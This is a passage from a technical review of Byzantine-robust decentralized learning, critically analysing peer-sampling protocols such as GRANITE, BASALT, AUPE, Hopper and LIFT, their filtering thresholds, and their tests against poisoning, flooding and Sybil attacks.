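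In a network of 300 nodes, each node soon has nearly the complete membership list that RPEL assumes. In a large network, the bound gives little assurance while the list is filling up. With 100,000 nodes, a tenth of them attackers, and the same 20 peers and 30 starting addresses, the bound takes more than 200,000 rounds to fall to 50%. It falls this slowly partly because the formula fixes the arrival rate of honest identifiers at its starting value, although they arrive faster as histories improve.

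### The filtering threshold

Even with a known attacker share, the number of attackers among 20 peers varies from round to round. GRANITE sets the assumed attacker count $\hat b$ with a Chernoff bound, a standard upper limit on how far a sum of independent yes-or-no draws rises above its mean. If $a=sB(t)$ is the expected number of attackers and $\theta$ the accepted failure probability, then

$$\hat b(t)=a+\frac{\ell+\sqrt{\ell^2+8a\ell}}{2},\qquad \ell=\ln\frac{1}{\theta},$$

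with a cap at $s-1$. The table gives the result for 20 peers and $\theta=0.001$. Its last column comes from adding up the binomial probabilities directly, and is the smallest number that a sample exceeds with a probability of at most 0.001.

| Attacker share B(t) | Expected attackers among 20 peers | Threshold from the formula | Threshold from exact probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2 | 11.7 | 7 |
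| 20% | 4 | 15.7 | 10 |
| 30% | 6 | 19.2, capped at 19 | 13 |

At 10%, a node treats about 12 of its 20 peers as possible attackers, and at 30%, it treats all but one as such. Belal and colleagues consider the cap safe in practice because most samples contain at least one honest model. However, their rules keep the model nearest to the node's own, so an attacker can have its model kept by returning a near-copy of the node's. This can't pull the node far, but it can stop the node from learning anything from its peers.

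Exact probabilities would lower the thresholds considerably. They also show that no sampler can guarantee every node an honest majority. With 30% attackers and perfectly uniform draws, about 1.7% of 20-peer samples contain at least 11 attackers, so three or four of 210 honest nodes would draw such a sample each round.

The failure probability also applies to each sample separately. Over 100 rounds, 270 honest nodes draw 27,000 samples, so a probability of 0.001 allows up to 27 of them, on average, to exceed the threshold. RPEL's calculation uses 99% confidence over the whole run. By that standard, the formula would give a threshold of 20.1 with 10% attackers, which is more than the number of peers in a sample.

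### Clipping when the threshold is too high

GRANITE's main aggregation rule is clipped summation, the CS+ rule of Gaucher and colleagues, which takes its clipping length from the $2\hat b$-th longest difference. With $\hat b=12$, that is the 24th, but a node with 20 peers has only 20 differences. The clipping length is therefore undefined for such a node whenever $\hat b$ exceeds 10. At a failure probability of 0.001, this happens in every round of GRANITE's tests, since the bound never falls below 10% attackers.

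Belal and colleagues don't address this case. BASALT with clipped summation and a threshold of 19 collapsed under attack, so the software can't have clipped every difference to zero, which would have made nodes ignore their peers and train alone. It may instead have clipped every difference to the size of the shortest one. Either way, the runs used a rule that the published definition doesn't cover. GTS, which they also tested, has no such gap, because with a threshold of 12 it uses the eight nearest models.

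### GRANITE's tests against BASALT

Belal and colleagues trained models on 300 nodes with 20 peers each, using MNIST and Purchase100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes. The nodes' data differed only moderately. The attackers ran *Fall of Empires* or *A Little Is Enough* and flooded the peer sampler. In the main comparison, each attacker pushed a full list of attackers to two honest nodes per round, while each honest node pushed its list to one node. The results are F1 scores, which combine the share of predictions of a class that are correct with the share of the class's examples that the model finds.

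When 10% of nodes were attackers running *Fall of Empires*, GRANITE reached 93% accuracy on MNIST. BASALT reached 91% with a threshold of 19, but it failed with thresholds of 8 and 12. Under *A Little Is Enough*, with the same share of attackers, all versions did about equally well.

The difference was much larger with 30% attackers. Under *Fall of Empires*, BASALT with a threshold of 19 began to deteriorate at round 18 on MNIST and round 4 on Purchase100, then diverged. Under *A Little Is Enough*, it learned slowly until its slots got new ranking functions, after which its MNIST score fell from 67% to almost zero within 16 rounds. The results for the lower-threshold versions are hard to interpret because their stated formulas give thresholds of 24 and 36, which exceed the number of peers.

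Lost connections between honest nodes probably contributed to the collapse. Belal and colleagues measured the largest group of honest nodes that could all reach one another through honest nodes alone. With 10% attackers, the network stayed connected under both BASALT and GRANITE. With 30%, about 60% of the honest nodes were outside that group after 40 rounds of BASALT, while GRANITE kept the network connected.

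The comparison isn't entirely fair to BASALT, which Auvolat and colleagues designed for lists of 50 to 200 addresses. But short lists don't fully explain its weakness at high attacker shares. When Mukam and colleagues gave each node 160 addresses, attackers still filled more than 90% of the lists once they made up over 24% of the network.

GRANITE's performance also depended on the aggregation rule. On Purchase100, with 30% attackers running *Fall of Empires*, only GTS kept performing well, and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean was inadequate.

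The tests support the growing history more clearly than the adaptive threshold. With GRANITE's sampler, the measured share of attackers fell close to their true share within about 20 rounds. Even under unlimited flooding, it started at 32%, compared with the bound of 62%. On MNIST with 10% attackers, a fixed threshold of 12 gave the same learning curve as the adaptive one. A threshold of 8 was slower at first but ended at a comparable score, and a threshold of 4 failed. Belal and colleagues expect adaptation to help more on harder tasks, which they didn't test.

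### What "9 times sparser" means

GRANITE's abstract states that the method works on graphs up to nine times sparser than current theory requires. The figure is for 90 attackers among 300 nodes. Belal and colleagues assume that all 90 may surround the same honest node. Clipped summation must then be able to clip 180 differences, so a node would need at least 181 neighbours, about nine times GRANITE's 20. For GTS, the same reasoning gives a factor of 4.6. When 10% of nodes are attackers, the factors are 3.1 for clipped summation and 1.6 for GTS.

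These numbers are lower than the theory requires, as Belal and colleagues partly acknowledge by calling them lower bounds. The guarantee for CS+ covers at most one fifth attackers, so no graph satisfies it with 30%. With 10%, each node needs more than 120 honest neighbours and may also have up to 30 attackers, for a total of over seven times GRANITE's 20 peers.

More importantly, the comparison is between a guarantee that holds for the worst placement of attackers and an experiment with no guarantee. A fixed graph with 20 neighbours per node and randomly placed attackers might also have trained well, but Belal and colleagues didn't test one.

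Belal and colleagues leave a convergence theorem for GRANITE to future work. The method requires knowing $b$, or an upper bound on it, and assumes that each node starts with a random set of addresses. Because the history never deletes addresses, it would fill with those of departed nodes if many nodes left the network. Belal and colleagues expect most participants to stay, since the best models come late in training.

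Proofs exist for peer sampling itself, but only for far fewer attackers. In *A Fully-Distributed Protocol for Constructing Byzantine-Resilient Peer-to-Peer Networks* (Gupta and Pandurangan, 2025), nodes find peers by random walks, passing a token from neighbour to neighbour for a number of steps that grows with $\log n$. Honest nodes cut off neighbours that send too many tokens. Most honest nodes can then sample most other honest nodes almost uniformly, even while nodes join and leave. But the attackers' share must shrink towards zero as the network grows, so the proof doesn't cover networks where attackers remain 10% of the nodes.

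### Making false identities expensive

GRANITE excludes Sybil attacks from its analysis. BASALT counters them by ranking blocks of internet addresses as well as individual addresses, so an institution with millions of addresses gains little influence if they lie in few blocks. One of the largest internet providers could control about 100 million addresses, but Auvolat and colleagues estimate that these lie in only about 5,700 blocks. A botnet is harder to contain because its addresses are spread widely.

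This protection makes sampling non-uniform by design. An honest node in a crowded block gets fewer requests than one alone in its block, so its model has less influence. RPEL's theorem doesn't cover such unequal weights.

*Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) requires participants to complete a calculation that takes a set time. Additional processors can't speed it up, but others can check the result quickly. Nodes that behave honestly have less work to do. The protocol records participation on a blockchain and combines updates with a robust rule. In tests on one benchmark dataset, it was more resilient than existing methods under three poisoning attacks. Each identity requires computing time, but an attacker with many machines can still run many identities.

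### Counting how often identifiers appear

When attackers flood nodes with their identifiers, those identifiers arrive more often than honest ones. AUPE, which Mukam and colleagues first presented in 2024, uses this difference to filter the pushed and pulled parts of a Brahms list. Each node counts how often it has received each identifier. It then admits an identifier to a small pool of candidates with a probability equal to the lowest count of any identifier divided by that identifier's own count. If the rarest identifier has arrived 5 times and another has arrived 100 times, each new arrival of the more frequent one has a 5% chance of being admitted.

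In the simulation with 26% attackers, this reduced the attackers' share of the lists to 46%, from 77% under Brahms. AUPE can improve further if some nodes have trusted hardware, a protected part of the processor that runs only verified code. These nodes recognise each other secretly and average their counts, so they detect a flood sooner. With 30% attackers and 10% trusted nodes, the attackers' share of the lists was a fifth lower than under Brahms. With 40% attackers, the advantage over Brahms disappeared.

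An attacker can defeat AUPE's counts by behaving normally before it starts flooding. Suppose every identifier has a count of 1,000 when the flood begins, and attackers' identifiers then arrive ten times as often as honest ones. Once each honest identifier has arrived ten more times, its count is 1,010 and each attacker's is 1,100, so AUPE treats them almost equally. *Hopper* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026) simulated this attack with 1,000 nodes, a fifth of them attackers. When the attackers started flooding after 10,000 rounds, their share of AUPE's lists jumped from 20% to about 68%, and it stayed above 20% for the remaining 10,000 rounds.

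Hopper stores approximate counts in a fixed amount of memory and halves them all whenever the memory fills, so older behaviour counts for less and a new flood shows up within a few hundred rounds. With 500 bytes of memory per node and no trusted nodes, attackers' average share of the lists after the flood began was 26% when they made up 20% of the network, and 47% when they made up 30%.

Neither AUPE nor Hopper has been tested on learning, and Mukam and colleagues leave such tests of Hopper to future work. A rough estimate from the figures is that, if every list has the average attacker share and each node uses 20 peers, about 0.5% of samples lack an honest majority when the share is 26%, and 31% do when it is 47%. Hopper's success against the delayed attack therefore wouldn't make robust training safe with 30% attackers and such short lists.

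Trusted nodes helped Hopper mainly at the start of the flood, when they cut the peak attacker share by up to 38%. Over the longer run, their effect ranged from a small gain to a small loss. Attackers can also try to identify trusted nodes, whose lists contain fewer attackers, and they do so more accurately as the number of trusted nodes rises.

### Electing hubs at random

Random choice can also select a few nodes to aggregate models for everyone. In the Elevator protocol, nodes exchange address lists and favour the addresses that appear most often, so that a set number of nodes become hubs linked to the whole network. *HEAL* (Legheraba, Galkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) uses these hubs for learning. Each node sends its trained model to one or more hubs. The hubs average what they receive, exchange their averages and return a shared model.

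In tests with only honest nodes, HEAL reached about 95% accuracy on MNIST with 100 nodes and 5 hubs. This was as good as training with an ordinary server, while gossip-based methods reached 91%. HEAL also kept working after hubs crashed, because new ones soon emerged. An attacker that became a hub could do much more damage than a crash, because the hubs use plain averages and each waits for a model from every other hub. A single attacker among them could halt the exchange by staying silent.

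Attackers can easily become hubs. *LIFT* (Legheraba, Rachdi and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1,000 nodes with 10 hubs, where attackers answered requests with lists of each other's addresses. When 1% of nodes were attackers, an average of 1.3 hubs were attackers. At around 2%, attackers began to take over the hubs systematically, and at 5%, all 10 hubs were attackers.

LIFT replaces the hubs once, after 100 cycles. Every honest node feeds the identifiers of the current hubs into the same random number generator, so they all choose the same new hubs without further messages. With 5% attackers, 0.3 of about 9.6 hubs were attackers at the end. With 10%, the attackers gradually returned and held 3.2 of 7.8 hubs, and with 15% they held a majority, 4.2 of 6.7.

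These figures may be too favourable, because attackers who hold all the old hubs also influence the seed for the draw. When attackers make up 5% of the network, about one seed in half a million would give them six or more of the 10 new hubs. If they can choose which 10 of their 50 nodes serve as the old hubs, they can search in advance for a combination that produces such a seed. LIFT's abstract refers to a cryptographically secure generator, but the protocol description specifies Java's ordinary one. Even a secure generator wouldn't prevent the search, since every node can compute its output from a known seed. Legheraba and colleagues tested LIFT only on hub selection and left attacks with false models to later work.

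Hubs make training almost as efficient as a server does, but they bring back a small group worth attacking.

### Attackers who delay their answers

An attacker that cannot influence which peers are sampled can still refuse to answer in time. With 10 attackers among 100 nodes, 82% of samples of 15 peers contain at least one of them. If every node waited for all its peers, the attackers could stall most of the network in every round.

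RPEL's synchronous rounds rule this out, because only attackers can miss the deadline. A node can replace the missing models with any values, since the aggregation rule already withstands arbitrary values from attackers.

Without a reliable deadline, each sample faces the same limit that El-Mhamdi and colleagues proved for all-to-all exchange. A node can wait for only $s-\hat b$ answers, so an honest majority, counting its own model, requires

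$$s+1>3\hat b.$$

The share of attackers that a sample can tolerate falls from one half to one third. With 100 nodes, 10 attackers, 200 rounds and 99% confidence, a node needs to contact 27 peers instead of 16.

Even then, the answers may belong to different rounds. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* reports tests in which some nodes kept resending old models. The old models mainly slowed training, while false models raised the final loss. *Boosting Asynchronous Decentralized Learning with Model Fragmentation* (Biswas, Kermarrec and colleagues, 2025) reduces the effect of slow connections by splitting each model into pieces. A node sends each piece to a different random sample of nodes while it continues to train. This method addresses slow nodes rather than dishonest ones, and because senders choose the recipients, attackers could flood them as they can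 in Epidemic Learning.

Changing partners at random limits the harm from nodes that stay silent. In *Asynchronous Secure Federated Learning with Byzantine aggregators* (2026), clients send their updates to several coordinators, some of which may drop updates or never return a combined model. The protocol reassigns clients at random every round, so no client is stuck with a bad coordinator. Drawing new peers in RPEL similarly limits the harm from those that don't answer.

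BLADE, a four-page paper that Ferreira, Alonso and Pereira published in 2025, addresses training that is decentralised, asynchronous and under attack. According to Mukam and colleagues' survey of related work, BLADE relies on robust aggregation of updates from nodes with differing data. It doesn't correct biased streams of identifiers, so nodes in an open network would still need a protected peer sampler.
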